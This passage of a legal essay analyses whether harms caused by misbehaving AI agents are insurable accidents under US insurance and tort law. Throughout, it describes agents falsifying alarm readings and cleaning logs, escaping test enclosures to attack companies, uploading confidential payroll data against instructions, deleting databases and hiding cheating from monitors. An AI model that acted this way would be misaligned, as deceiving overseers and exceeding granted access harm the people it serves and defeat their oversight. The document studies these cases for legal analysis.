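The insurer would answer that Hecht was a person who made his own decisions, whereas the agent is software that the company chose to run. On this view, the company's own heating system did what the company had set it up to do, so there was no independent event. The Ninth Circuit's description of Perplexity's shopping assistant as "a tool, not a person" would help the insurer.

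That argument is weaker than it sounds, because California's test requires an unexpected happening but does not require a person to cause it. In *Geddes & Smith v. St. Paul Mercury* (1959), a company supplied aluminum doors that failed after builders installed them. The company had supplied the doors deliberately, but the California Supreme Court treated their failures as accidents. The property company can therefore accept that its agent is a product and still argue that the product's failure was an accident.

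The insurer has a better argument if the harmful behavior is what the company wanted from its agent. If the company had rewarded the agent for every unit of energy saved and told it nothing about pipes, the agent would have been working as designed when it turned off the heat on an empty floor, and the burst pipe would have been a direct result. That resembles the allegations against Meta. The falsified reading is different, because the company wanted a working alarm and gained nothing from a broken one. A court would probably give the falsification a lot of weight, since a working alarm might have let someone turn the heat back on in time.

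The same distinction is harder to apply to a developer such as OpenAI, which trained its research model to be highly persistent and deliberately switched off safety filters. An insurer would say that a break-in is the natural result of combining persistence and hacking skill without restraints. OpenAI could answer that it also built an enclosure and told the agents to stay within their assigned targets, so the break-in was contrary to what it intended. I doubt courts would agree on which description is right.

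A close case could depend on what the company already knew. In *Navigators v. Moorefield* (2016), a California contractor had floor tiles installed despite knowing that moisture was coming through the concrete. It underestimated the problem, and the floor failed. The court found no accident because the damage came from a risk the contractor knew about. A property company that had twice caught its agent falsifying alarms and left it running would face a similar argument, while one that had never seen such behavior would not.

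Plaintiffs therefore have reason to be careful about what they allege. Accusing a company of deliberately removing safeguards may help win punitive damages, but the insurer can quote the accusation when it refuses to pay. California's complaint against OpenAI describes deliberate choices and an "entirely foreseeable" attack. The photographer, who mainly wants a defendant that can pay, would do better to describe oversights and mistakes.

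### Willful acts under California law

California also limits what an insurer may cover, whatever the policy says. Under section 533 of its Insurance Code, an insurer is not liable for a loss caused by the insured's willful act, but negligence by the insured or the insured's agents does not excuse the insurer.

In *Clemmer v. Hartford* (1978), the California Supreme Court explained that an act can be intentional under ordinary tort rules without being willful under section 533. A later appeals court described a willful act as one done to cause damage, or done intentionally by someone who knows that damage is highly probable or substantially certain. An executive who told the heating agent to freeze out an unwanted tenant would easily meet that definition, but a manager who forgot to check the agent's logs would not.

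Section 533 concerns the insured's own willfulness. Everyone in *Ledesma* accepted that it barred coverage for Hecht's abuse, but it did not bar coverage for his employer's negligence. The court had ruled similarly in *Minkler v. Safeco* (2010), in which a Little League coach allegedly molested a boy in the home of the coach's mother. The same homeowner's policy insured both mother and son, and its exclusion for intentional acts did not remove the mother's coverage for failing to stop him.

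An AI agent is not an insured, so section 533 should not apply just because the agent acted deliberately. It probably would not apply even if a court found the company vicariously liable for the agent. In *Arenson v. National Automobile* (1955), a boy set fire to a school and his father had to pay for the damage. The California Supreme Court held that section 533 did not bar the insurance claim, because the father was not personally at fault.

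### An agent that plans but cannot understand wrongness

Suppose an insurer persuaded a court to look at the agent's own state of mind anyway. The agent planned the falsification and predicted the burst pipe, but it may not have really understood that harming the photographer was wrong. Courts have disagreed about similar cases, in which people committed violence while severely mentally ill.

In *Ruvolo v. American Casualty* (1963), a physician had shot and killed a colleague, and doctors found him insane. The New Jersey Supreme Court held that a killing is not intentional for insurance purposes if mental illness has deprived the insured of the capacity to govern his conduct by reason and he acts on an irrational impulse. The Virginia Supreme Court took a stricter view in *Johnson v. Insurance Company of North America* (1986), where a mentally ill man had shot another man. He may not have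 been able to tell right from wrong, but he knew he was shooting a person and meant to do it. The court held that the exclusion for intended injury applied.

Under *Johnson*, the heating agent's failure to understand wrongness would not matter. It predicted the damage and went ahead, so a court that treated it like a person could find that it expected the harm. *Ruvolo* would probably not help the property company, because the agent reasoned quite well from its target to the falsified reading and was not acting on an irrational impulse. Some of the ExploitGym agents also wrote that their actions were unauthorized, so it would be hard to argue that they could not take a rule into account.

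But the reason for covering an insane person's acts still applies. Such a person has not chosen to turn a chance loss into a certain one, and the threat of losing insurance would not have stopped him. The property company did not choose the flood either, and the agent has no insurance to lose. This is a reason to ask what the company intended and disregard the agent's moral understanding.

### Whether the company expects what its AI expects

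If a court imputed the agent's predictions to the company, they might still count against it. The law firm Norton Rose Fulbright (2018) considered this problem in an article on the Bermuda Form, a policy that large companies buy to cover very big liability claims. The form excludes injury "expected or intended by any Insured".

In the firm's hypothetical, people claim that a product called Cherry injured them. The manufacturer handles its insurance paperwork with an AI system that has access to the clinical trials, later safety reports and past claims. The article proposes to begin by treating the system like a human employee and asking what information it had. If the system had all the evidence that Cherry was dangerous, a court might deem it to know of the danger. Lawyers could then examine its program to see what injuries it predicted or could have predicted.

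A system that calculated that Cherry would injure 500 people expected those injuries in some useful sense, but a system that only stored the trial results did not. A court that counts every prediction the system could have made is applying an objective test. For courts that do apply such a test, Norton Rose Fulbright suggests asking what a reasonable company in the insured's position would have expected, with no adjustment for its use of AI.

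The article imputes knowledge for a good reason in another example, where the AI system fails to tell the insurer promptly about a claim. Without imputation, the company could use its own system's incompetence to excuse breaking a duty to the insurer. That reason is much weaker for the flood, because the company did not use the agent to avoid learning about frozen pipes, and the agent actively hid the danger from it. Treating the agent's prediction as the company's would remove coverage for an event the company neither wanted nor foresaw.

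The answer should change if the agent reports its prediction. If the agent had messaged a manager that the pipe would almost certainly burst that night, and the manager had read the message and done nothing, the company itself would have expected the burst. Failing to read the message would be closer to ordinary negligence, unless someone avoided reading it on purpose.

### Harm that is certain in total

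A company that uses AI agents on a large scale may be sure that they will cause harm without knowing where. Suppose the property company's agents adjust the heating ten million times a year, and one adjustment in 100,000 damages a tenant's property. If p is the chance of damage per adjustment and n is the number of adjustments, the average number of damaging adjustments is np. If the adjustments are independent, the chance of at least one is

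1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

| Adjustments | Average number that cause damage | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00001 | 0.001% |
| 10,000 | 0.1 | About 10% |
| 100,000 | 1 | About 63% |
| 1,000,000 | 10 | More than 99.99% |
| 10,000,000 | 100 | Practically 100% |

An insurer might argue that the company expected the damage because it knew that about 100 tenants a year would have their property damaged. The substantial-certainty rule applied in *Garratt v. Dailey* gives this argument some support. Scheuermann illustrates the difficulty with the example of a manufacturer that makes thousands of widgets and knows from experience that some will injure people. The manufacturer seems to fall within the rule, yet courts normally treat such injuries under negligence or strict liability.

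Insurers provide cover despite this kind of certainty. Knutsen and Stempel observe that a trucking company knows some of its trucks will crash however good its safety program is, and that business auto insurance exists to cover those crashes. They conclude that courts must read the exclusion for expected harm narrowly enough to allow that cover. The photographer is claiming for one flood, and the company had no reason to expect it on that night.

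A predictable total even makes the insurer's work easier. If the adjustments are independent, the yearly number of damaging ones will usually fall between 80 and 120. At $50,000 each, they would cost about $5 million a year. The company would gain little by paying an insurer slightly more than that to cover such a predictable cost, so it might prefer to pay the first $5 million itself and insure against losses above that amount. Predictability affects what insurance is worth buying, but each flood would still be an accident.

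The company's position gets worse as its knowledge becomes more specific. Suppose it discovers that most of the damage happens in buildings with one type of sensor when the temperature falls below −15°C, and that in those conditions the agent causes a burst pipe nine times out of ten. If it leaves the agent in charge of one of those buildings on a night that cold, it expects that particular flood. A trucking company that sends out a truck with no brakes is in much the same position, even if its overall crash rate is normal.

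Losses from AI agents are also harder to predict than losses from truck drivers. Drivers make mostly separate mistakes, but thousands of agents may run on the same model, so a faulty update could raise the rate of damage tenfold overnight, giving the company 1,000 floods instead of 100. Such a jump would be very expensive for an insurer, but the possibility of one makes the losses less certain beforehand, which strengthens the argument that they were fortuitous.

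Even if a company expected some injuries, the Bermuda Form does not treat further injuries as expected if they occur "at a level or rate vastly greater in order of magnitude". A company that expected 100 floods probably could not use this clause for the 101st, but it would have a strong case if there were 1,000. Norton Rose Fulbright notes that the form does not define "level or rate", and that lawyers disagree about whether to count only injuries or also the number and cost of claims. AI agents would add another dispute, because if the property company doubled its agents' work and had 200 floods, the level of damage would have doubled while the rate per adjustment stayed the same.

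## Cyber, crime and AI-specific insurance policies

A company that meant to cause harm usually cannot claim on its liability policy. Some other policies, including crime policies, pay only if somebody meant to do wrong. A shop can claim on a crime policy if its cashier steals $50,000, but usually not if the cashier gives away that amount by mistake. If the cashier were an AI agent, the shop would want to prove that the agent caused the loss on purpose.

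### Theft, fraud and honest mistakes

Many American insurers use standard forms from the Insurance Services Office (ISO). Its *Commercial Crime Policy* (2021) covers employee theft and defines theft as an "unlawful taking of property". Older policies often required a "manifest intent" to cause the employer a loss. PropertyCasualty360 (2008), an insurance publication, explains that insurers added this phrase to avoid paying for bookkeeping errors.

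A New York appeals court considered the phrase "manifest intent" in *KeyBank v. National Union* (2015). A bank employee had passed checks to a property developer instead of depositing them with the bank. The insurer argued that he had meant to spare the bank a loss by letting the developer finish a project. New York Appellate Digest's *The Meaning of “Manifest Intent” in the Context of a Fidelity Bond* (2015) quotes the court's description of a continuum from embezzlement to dishonesty toward outsiders that is meant to benefit the employer. The policy does not cover the latter. An employee who is substantially certain that the employer will bear the loss has the required intent. The court left open whether this employee had that intent, according to PropertyCasualty360's *Manifest Intent* (2015).

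On that continuum, an agent that secretly spent company money on a goal of its own would resemble an embezzler. An agent that cheated outsiders to finish its assigned work would fall near the other end. So scheming that might help a company escape vicarious liability could also help it claim insurance for its own losses, if the agent counted as an employee.

An AI system does not qualify as an employee under the ISO form, which requires an employee to be a "natural person" and ordinary staff to receive a salary, wages or commissions. Even if courts adopted Diamantis's proposal to treat algorithms as employees when deciding liability, they would still have to apply the definition in the insurance contract.

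The same ISO policy covers computer fraud, in which a fraudulent entry or change of data sends money or property beyond the company's control. For this coverage, the form's definition of an occurrence includes events "not committed by any person". A company could therefore argue that its agent committed fraud by entering a false invoice. Functional intent would matter a great deal, because a false entry may be fraudulent if the agent made it to deceive, but not if it was a mistake. The insurer Chubb's guide *Insurance purchasing in the age of AI* predicts disputes over this distinction when an AI tool pays the wrong person, and warns that many crime policies don't cover pure error.

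The company would then face an exclusion for fraudulent entries by an employee or "other person or entity with authorized access". To avoid it, the company would have to argue that its agent could commit fraud but was not an "entity". That argument is possible, since deception doesn't require legal personhood and courts read exclusions narrowly, but it would be awkward.

Even without such an exclusion, a claim can fail because the user had a valid login. Universal American, a health care company, lost more than $18 million to claims for services that nobody had performed (Justia's *Universal Am. Corp. v Nat’l Union Fire Ins. Co. of Pittsburgh, PA* (2015)). Its policy covered the "fraudulent entry" of data. New York's highest court held that the phrase meant unauthorized access to the computer system, not false information entered by authorized users (Simpson Thacher's *New York Court of Appeals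 Limits Scope of Cyber Coverage to Hacking* (2015)).

Intent can create coverage under one policy and remove it under another. Roney (1978), a federal appeals judge, described a dispute over a bank's two policies. One covered losses from an employee's "dishonest or fraudulent" acts. The other insured directors and officers against lawsuits but excluded deliberate dishonesty. A company whose AI agent misbehaves might likewise tell its crime insurer that the agent acted deliberately and its liability insurer that the harm was an accident. These positions are consistent, because the crime claim depends on what the agent was doing and the liability claim depends mainly on what the company intended.

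### One leak under four policies

Suppose an accounting firm gives an AI agent a login to a client's payroll files, asks it why the totals don't match, and tells it to keep the files on the firm's systems. The agent notes this last instruction in its reasoning trace, then uploads the records of 4,000 workers to an online tool that will compare them faster. Nobody at the firm knows what the agent is doing. The tool makes the records public, and the client sues the firm, which also has to pay for an investigation and for letters to the workers.

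**General liability.** The property damage coverage wouldn't help because it doesn't extend to data. But another part of the policy, Coverage B, covers specific wrongs, including publishing material that violates a person's privacy, and doesn't require an accident. It excludes violations the insured commits knowingly, but the firm could answer that it didn't know about the upload. However, many insurers had already ruled out this argument by adding exclusions for disclosing confidential information.

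ISO added another obstacle in January 2026, when it offered insurers three optional exclusions for generative AI. The broadest removes coverage for injury or damage "arising out of" a trained system "with the ability to create content or responses" (reproduced in PropertyCasualty360, 2025). A narrower one, ISO's *Exclusion* (2025), applies only to Coverage B, and the third applies to a company's products and completed work. An agent built on a language model almost certainly fits the definition, so either of the first two would probably defeat the accounting firm's claim.

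None of these exclusions mentions intent. If the property company in the earlier example had the broadest exclusion in its policy, it could prove that the flood was an accident and still have no coverage. The result might be different if a simpler program that only predicted temperatures had controlled the heating, although the word "responses" is vague enough to be disputed.

Lawyers and insurers disagree about whether ordinary policies covered AI before these exclusions existed. PropertyCasualty360's analysis describes the forms as clarifying that the standard policy was never meant to cover such losses, but also says that adding one will generally reduce coverage. Crawford (2026), in *The Continued Rise of Generative AI Exclusions in Commercial Insurance Policies*, argues that the new exclusions are a strong sign that existing policies do cover AI. The inference is reasonable but not conclusive,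 since insurers also add exclusions to avoid litigating doubtful cases.

**Cyber.** Coverage would depend on which event the firm's policy requires. Morgan Lewis' *When a Cyber Loss Has No Conventional Hacker* lists common terms such as "privacy event", "security failure" and "unauthorized access", and notes that the wording varies widely. A policy that covers any exposure of private data would probably cover the leak, whatever the agent was trying to do.

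If the policy requires unauthorized access, the insurer would point out that the agent had permission to open the files. The firm would answer that permission to read a file is not permission to publish it. *Universal American* favors the insurer, because the court distinguished misuse by authorized users from hacking. The firm would have an even harder time getting coverage under a policy that requires a malicious act, since the agent was trying to make the totals match. That wording would fit better if the agent had leaked the file to hurt the client.

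Hugging Face would have had a simpler claim under a cyber policy of its own. Nobody had given the agents permission to enter its servers, so their access was unauthorized whatever their motives. The insurer would have a serious objection only if the policy required a human attacker or malice.

Agents can also destroy data without an intruder. *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (Salangsang, 2026) cites an AI coding agent that deleted production databases at PocketOS, a software company, in April 2026. If an agent has permission to delete files and deletes the wrong ones, its owner may need a policy that covers system failures as well as attacks.

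**Crime.** The accounting firm would almost certainly get nothing from the ISO crime policy. The form excludes losses from disclosing confidential information and the costs of a data breach, and it doesn't count electronic data as property. It covers theft from a client only if an identified employee committed it. A human accountant who sold the payroll file would cause much the same uninsured loss, so proving that the agent acted deliberately would not help the firm.

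**Professional liability insurance**, also called errors and omissions insurance, is the firm's best chance of coverage. It covers claims that a business was careless in its work for clients. Fenwick's *The End of ‘Silent AI’?* describes the version for technology companies as covering "negligent acts, errors, or omissions" in products and services. The insurer would ask whether the agent's work was part of the firm's professional services and whether anyone at the firm had been dishonest.

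The insurer might add that knowingly breaking an instruction is not an "error". But the client can sue over the firm's own error of giving an agent the whole payroll and an open internet connection without checking what it did. The same distinction between a deliberate act and careless supervision helped the construction firm in *Ledesma*. The valid login could even support the claim, as evidence that the firm gave the agent too much access.

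A broad AI exclusion could remove this coverage too. In April 2026, Hopkins showed insurers at Lloyd's of London a specimen "absolute exclusion" for claims arising from the use of AI "by any person or entity" (*AI and Policy Wordings*). It specifically excludes claims over inadequate AI training and policies, and over any breach of a duty concerning the "containment" of AI. A developer sued for letting its agents escape would find it hard to argue that the clause didn't apply. According to Big “I”'s *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, the insurer Berkley has introduced an exclusion that opens with much the same words. Fenwick reports that such clauses have appeared mainly in policies that protect managers and employers from lawsuits, although some insurers are also narrowing coverage for technology errors.

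### Cyber insurers after the 2026 attacks

Cyber insurers have been more willing to keep covering AI. In August 2026, after OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their agents had escaped tests and attacked companies, Reuters reported that insurers including MSIG, QBE and Beazley were reviewing their policies. According to the report, published in Claims Journal as *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026), insurers were mostly clarifying how existing wording applies to AI rather than adding exclusions. QBE's head of cyber, Serene Davis, said losses remain covered if an AI-related event leads to a conventional cyber incident.

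That helps the accounting firm if its insurer regards the leak as a conventional data breach. It helps less when a company's agent causes an expensive loss without a breach or an outage. Claims Journal reports that some insurers may treat a costly decision by an agent "acting as designed" as a non-cyber event. Executives also described discussions about excluding failures in which one AI model causes losses at many companies at once.

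Beazley followed in September by adding a "clarifying endorsement" to its cyber policy, which explains how existing coverage applies to AI-related attacks (Insurance Age's *Beazley addresses rise in AI-related cyber threats with new endorsement* (2026)). Another insurer, Coalition, had already expanded its definition of a security failure to include failures that AI causes, according to Insurtech Insights. The accounting firm might still struggle to claim under that definition, because its agent didn't need to defeat any security to open the files.

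In April 2026, the broker Assured's *FT Coverage on AI and Cyber Insurance* discussed reports that QBE and Beazley were placing lower limits on what they would pay for certain losses, including regulatory fines over the misuse of AI and losses from "LLMjacking", in which criminals use a company's AI systems without permission. Axa XL, by contrast, extended its cyber coverage to risks from companies' internal generative AI, but excluded those associated with popular chatbots such as ChatGPT and Microsoft Copilot (Insurance Post's *Axa XL extends cyber cover to internal GenAI risks*).

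Browne Jacobson's *When AI goes off-script* argues that the Hugging Face attack was not a malfunction, because breaking in was the agent's most efficient route to its objective. The conclusion that it was not a malfunction is persuasive, and it matters to any company whose policy covers only malfunctions. The claim about efficiency is doubtful, because submitting a computed flag would have been quicker. "Acting as designed" isn't a good description either, since OpenAI's instructions were to stay within the assigned targets. An insurer whose only categories are "malfunction" and "acting as designed" will have trouble classifying an agent that works skillfully toward something its owner didn't want.

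### Policies for AI that performs badly

Some newer policies avoid this problem by basing coverage on whether an AI system did what people expected. Armilla, an AI insurance company, says its liability coverage applies when an AI system fails "to perform as intended" and causes damages. Insurance Business' *Chaucer and Armilla AI launch AI liability insurance* adds that the policy covers "deviations from expected AI behavior". Coverage depends on what the people using the system intended, so the insurer shouldn't need to decide whether the system had an intention of its own.

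The payroll agent departed from its instructions, which should satisfy that description whether it misunderstood them or ignored them. The heating agent would be a harder case if its owner had rewarded it only for saving energy. If a pipe then burst, the insurer could argue that the agent performed as intended, and the owner could argue that nobody intended the flood. Clear instructions would help settle such a claim, but owners need insurance partly because they can't list every unwanted result in advance.

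Other policies use a numerical standard. Mosaic Insurance and Munich Re offer up to €15 million in coverage that pays when a system misses an accuracy target agreed in advance, according to The Royal Gazette. The target depends on the model and on the guarantee its provider gives customers. A test can show whether the system met the target, so nobody has to interpret a reasoning trace.

But a rare disaster may not breach a guarantee of average performance. Suppose a provider guarantees that its agent will handle 99 percent of payroll tasks correctly. In 100,000 tasks, the agent could make 1,000 mistakes without breaching the guarantee, and one catastrophic leak would add only 0.001 percentage points to its error rate. Munich Re describes its AI insurance as suited to frequent, small losses that add up.

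Vanguard AI, which Chaucer and Armilla launched in February 2026, combines cyber and technology coverage with a separate policy for AI liability. Armilla (2026) says the AI policy covers losses from model behavior, including "AI agent actions", if "no cyber event has occurred". The AI policy offers at least $25 million, separate from the $10 million limit for cyber losses. If an incident involves both, the insurers divide the claim by type of harm under preset rules. This should reduce the risk that each insurer tells the accounting firm to claim from the other. The insurers may still disagree about whether a leak by an agent with a valid login was a cyber event, but the firm would have less at stake.

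Intent becomes relevant again in a policy from Testudo, another specialist, which Big “I” reports covers the "unintentional disclosure" of protected information in AI outputs. The payroll agent uploaded the file deliberately, but the firm did not mean to disclose anything, so the firm should be covered if "unintentional" refers to the policyholder. Naming the policyholder in the clause would prevent an argument about the agent's state of mind. Testudo's plans at launch excluded developers of generative AI, on the grounds that traditional policies such as technology errors and omissions insurance already cover them. A company in OpenAI's position would therefore have to rely on a type of policy that some insurers are now narrowing.

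## Where the legal and technical classifications agree and where they clash

### What AI researchers mean by an accident

AI safety researchers use the word "accident" in several ways, and the oldest is close to how insurers use it. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) defines accidents as "unintended and harmful behavior" that may emerge from poor design. One example is an office-cleaning robot whose reward depends on seeing no mess. It might switch off its camera or cover a spill with something it can't see through. Both would be accidents, however clever the robot was, because the designer wanted a clean office.

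This definition is written from the designer's standpoint and lists carelessness about training among the causes of accidents. Like a liability policy, it can classify a harm as accidental even if somebody should have prevented it.

Researchers usually contrasted accidents with misuse, in which a person deliberately uses AI to do harm. *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019) added structural risk, which comes from the pressures on people who build and use AI. One of its examples is the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in 2018. Investigators found that the car had detected the victim early enough to stop, although commentators had first blamed its vision. Engineers had turned off its emergency braking because they feared that an oversensitive system would make the car look bad beside its rivals. Nobody intended the death, so it was an accident in the 2016 sense. But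 the engineers' decision to turn off the braking matters most for negligence, and anyone who examined only the car's last few seconds would miss it.

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey, defines "accident" more narrowly, as an unintentional failure by developers who follow reasonable safety practices. This definition excludes negligence, the main thing liability insurance covers. A safety researcher and an insurer could therefore agree on all the facts of an incident but disagree about whether it was an accident.

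### Two meanings of "knowingly"

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind, divides unintended harm mainly by what the AI system knows. It calls a harmful output a mistake if the system did not know the output would cause harm the developer didn't intend, and misalignment if the system knowingly causes harm against the developer's intent. For example, an agent makes a mistake if it burns out a power line because it doesn't know the line needs maintenance, but it is misaligned if it gives its overseers a convincing answer it knows to be wrong.

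This resembles the legal line between negligence and knowledge, but "know" is much broader here. For Shah and colleagues, a system knows the reasons for its output if they are present in the system or its training, even if it can't state them. They call these reasons intrinsic, and researchers might find one by training a probe, a small program that reads a model's internal activity. Extrinsic reasons lie in the outside world, so if a chatbot jokes about death without having been told that the user is at a funeral, the joke is a mistake.

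A model that helps a bank decide on loans might give applicants from a minority group lower scores. If part of the model changes the score according to group membership, the model is misaligned, so it knowingly causes harm in DeepMind's sense. Shah and colleagues compare such hidden factors to a person's unconscious biases. But a loan officer with an unconscious bias does not act knowingly under criminal law, which requires awareness.

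The CoinRun agent that ran past its coin would also count as "knowing" under the technical classification if it had hurt someone, because Shah and colleagues treat goal misgeneralization and specification gaming as the two sources of misalignment. Under the law, it would count as having very little knowledge, because it had no information that running to the right was wrong.

DeepMind's distinction between misalignment and mistakes also does not match the law's distinction between recklessness and negligence. An agent that notes that a cleanup script might delete a customer's records, and runs it without checking, is reckless by legal standards. Shah and colleagues would probably call it misaligned, because its disregard for the risk is an intrinsic reason. An agent that lacks an important fact makes a mistake whether or not a careful person would have asked about that fact, so "mistake"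 includes both negligence and blameless error.

The mismatch is reasonable because Shah and colleagues sort harms by which safeguards would prevent them, while courts sort harms partly to decide who deserves punishment. Testing and better information reduce mistakes, but misalignment requires safeguards that still work if the AI tries to get around them. Confusion can arise when one group uses the other's terms. If a developer reported that its model "knowingly" caused harm, a plaintiff's lawyer could quote the report, and jurors would probably take the word in its ordinary sense.

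### One robot under three doctrines

Suppose a company sells the cleaning robot to a hotel, and it misbehaves in one of three ways:

- **Specification gaming.** Training rewarded the robot for leaving no visible mess, so it hides a spill under a rug and a guest slips.
- **Goal misgeneralization.** The robot trained in offices where everything on the floor was trash, so it throws away a guest's hearing aid.
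- **Scheming.** The robot has worked out that staff check its cleaning log, so it hides the spill and records the floor as dry.

Nobody at the company wanted or knew about any of this. The insurance column follows the rule in most American states, which depends on what the company actually expected or intended.

| | Criminal intent | Tort foreseeability | Insurable accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification gaming | Company: none. Robot, if a court considered it: hid the spill on purpose, with the injury at most a side effect | Reasonable developer: foreseeable, because examples are common | Insured company: usually an accident, but the easiest of the three to dispute |
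| Goal misgeneralization | Company: none. Robot: threw the object away on purpose, with no sign that it knew this was wrong | Reasonable developer: some wrong goal is foreseeable, though perhaps not this one | Insured company: an accident |
| Scheming | Company: none. Robot: deceived the staff on purpose | Reasonable developer: increasingly foreseeable as tests find more of it | Insured company: an accident |

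In the insurance column, the robot's worst behavior, hiding a problem from everyone, gives the company one of its better claims. The problem was hidden from the company too, which is good evidence that the company did not expect the injury. A robot that games its reward is less sinister, but it did what the company had rewarded. An insurer could compare it to Instagram, whose design allegedly harmed children by working as Meta wanted. The company could reasonably answer that it wanted the floor cleaned and the robot hid the puddle instead.

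The robot's disposal of the hearing aid may also be more foreseeable than it looks. Courts ask whether the general kind of harm was foreseeable, and "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (Amodei et al., 2016) says that a cleaning robot should handle stray cellphones differently from stray candy wrappers. A developer would struggle to argue that nobody could have predicted a robot throwing away something valuable.

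### The argument that misalignment is an accident

A developer might defend itself with this argument:

1. No human intended the harm.
2. The AI's own aims do not count.
3. Harm that no one intended is an accident.

It would follow that harm from misalignment is an accident.

The first premise appears true of the attack on Hugging Face. In other cases, a prosecutor or plaintiff might deny it by showing that someone at the company was practically certain the harm would follow, because the law often treats such certainty as intent.

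TechNet (2026), a network of about 100 technology companies, supports the second premise. It told Rhode Island legislators that AI systems "do not possess intent, knowledge, or purpose" and generate outputs from statistical patterns. Ayres and Balkin also think current systems lack intentions, but they would often hold the company liable anyway. Gervais and Nay would deny the premise because they think courts should treat an AI's conduct as intentional when that serves the purpose of a legal rule.

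TechNet's description of how AI works doesn't settle whether an AI can have aims, since people make plans even though their brains are cells exchanging signals. The premise is mostly right for liability insurance, but for a different reason. Coverage depends on what the insured company expected or intended, so the robot's aims would not matter even if everyone agreed that it had some.

AI safety researchers disagree about the third premise. Krueger (2023), in *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, objects that calling a disaster an accident absolves developers who ignored an obvious risk. ("X-risk" is short for existential risk.) "A known side-effect is not an accident," he adds in the comments on his post. Steven Byrnes replied that people are often blamed for accidents, such as when someone drives with their eyes closed on a dare and accidentally crashes. Rohin Shah,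 later the first author of the DeepMind paper, pointed out that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing.

Insurance law is mostly consistent with Byrnes and Shah's view, since companies buy liability insurance largely to pay for accidents that were their own fault. But Krueger's remark about known side effects fits the exclusion for expected harm quite well. California courts would also reject the third premise in some cases, because they may find that harm from a deliberate act was not an accident if no unexpected event came between the act and the harm.

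The argument is therefore fairly good against an insurer, at least outside California, if the company did not expect the harm. It helps little against the guest who slipped, who can win by proving carelessness. At most, it shows a prosecutor that nobody had intent, which is no defense to an offense based on recklessness.

The argument could also mislead engineers. In *Insuring Emerging Risks from AI*, Weil, Pistillo and colleagues (2024) distinguish misalignment from "capabilities failure", in which a system isn't good enough at its task. They expect capabilities failures to become rarer and milder as AI improves, but warn that harm from misalignment may grow. For example, better vision would help a robot that can't recognize spills, but it might also make it harder to catch a robot that hides them.

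### Can safety testing cost a developer its insurance?

Suppose the robot's maker publishes tests showing that the robot sometimes hides spills. An injured guest can use the tests to argue that the injury was foreseeable, and the insurer can use them to argue that the company expected the injury. If both arguments succeed, the company must pay the guest from its own funds, and it might seem worse off than a rival that never tested its robots.

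But harm can be foreseeable at a much lower probability than it takes for harm to be expected. Under Learned Hand's formula, skipping a precaution is careless if the chance of harm exceeds the precaution's cost divided by the loss. If it costs $10 to have someone check the floor after a spill, and a fall costs $50,000, the threshold is 0.0002, or one injury in 5,000 spills. Suppose the rate estimated from the tests is one injury in 1,000 spills. Skipping the check is then careless, but any particular spill has a 99.9 percent chance of hurting nobody. The company would be liable, but as with the trucking company's crashes, its insurance would normally still cover it, even though some spill will eventually hurt somebody.

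The insurer's argument gets much stronger if the same failure keeps happening and the company doesn't fix it. In *City of Carter Lake v. Aetna* (1979), sewage repeatedly backed up into a house because a city pump kept failing. A federal appeals court explained that harm is expected only if it is substantially probable, which is a stricter test than reasonable foreseeability. The court treated the first flood as an accident but not the later ones, because by then the city knew the cause and had accepted the risk of another flood.

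The risk that tests will reduce a company's insurance coverage is more serious before a judge who reasons as Judge Rennie did in the Meta case, where he treated the foreseeable results of deliberate business decisions as not accidental. The risk doesn't arise if the company's policy already excludes AI altogether.

Avoiding tests would be a poor response. A company can't actually expect a problem it has never looked for, so not testing might protect its insurance coverage. But failing to test can itself be careless, and an untested robot would probably injure more people. A company is worst off if it finds a nearly certain harm and sells the robot anyway, which is the right incentive.

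Publishing the test results doesn't change what the company knows, but it gives plaintiffs evidence they would otherwise need a lawsuit to obtain. It also informs customers, so a hotel that had read the results might find it harder to tell its own insurer that it expected no injuries. The company therefore has more reason to avoid publishing than to avoid testing. Hiding the results from the company's own insurer would also be dangerous, because California law lets an insurer cancel a policy from the start if the applicant concealed an important fact, even unintentionally.

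The law professor Gabriel Weil, who favors more liability for AI developers, also concedes that liability could push companies to eliminate "warning shots", the smaller incidents that reveal a danger, without doing much to prevent a catastrophe. Coding agents learned to hide their cheating from Baker and colleagues' monitor, which shows one way this could happen.

### Strict liability and the Rhode Island bill

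Under several proposals, including strict liability, it would matter less whether a harm was an accident. Weil and colleagues, who include researchers at the Institute for Law & AI, argue that negligence law will leave many victims of AI agents without compensation. Nobody has fully solved the problem of preventing misalignment, so a victim may be unable to name a precaution that a reasonable developer would have taken and that would have prevented the harm.

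TechNet objects that making companies liable no matter how careful they are removes their incentive to invest in safety. That seems wrong as a general claim, because a company that must pay for every injury saves money whenever preventing one costs less than compensating the victim. TechNet has a better point about open models, whose makers could be liable for later uses they knew nothing about and could not control.

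TechNet was responding to the Rhode Island General Assembly's *H 8052* (2026), a bill that four representatives introduced in February. It would make developers strictly liable for injuries from an AI's conduct if the same conduct by an adult human would be negligent, an intentional tort or a crime. The rule would not apply if a user, or a company that modified the system, intended the conduct or carelessly caused it. Courts would presume that the AI had the state of mind a person acting the same way would have, and developers could not argue that AI is incapable of mental states.

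The bill therefore makes the company's state of mind less important and the robot's more important. The robot that falsified its log would be an easy case, because a janitor who did the same would be at fault.

Developers would have a defense if the injury came from a "capabilities failure", in which the system performed worse than the user intended or could reasonably anticipate but did nothing that would be wrongful if a human did it. This is close to DeepMind's distinction between mistakes and misalignment. An earlier version of the bill, the Rhode Island General Assembly's *H 5224* (2025), allowed this defense only against strict liability, but the 2026 version extends it to liability under existing law. A company that carelessly sold a robot with poor vision might then defeat an ordinary negligence claim, because a human who could not see a spill would have done nothing wrong. Taking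 that claim away seems hard to justify in a bill meant to help victims.

### Compulsory insurance and punitive damages

Strict liability doesn't help a victim if the company can't pay. In a talk that Harvard College (2026) advertised, Weil proposed requiring developers to carry liability insurance, with the amount depending on how dangerous a model's capabilities might be. Weil and colleagues also recommend insurance mandates for some uses of AI, though some of the group work for an insurer that could gain from such a rule.

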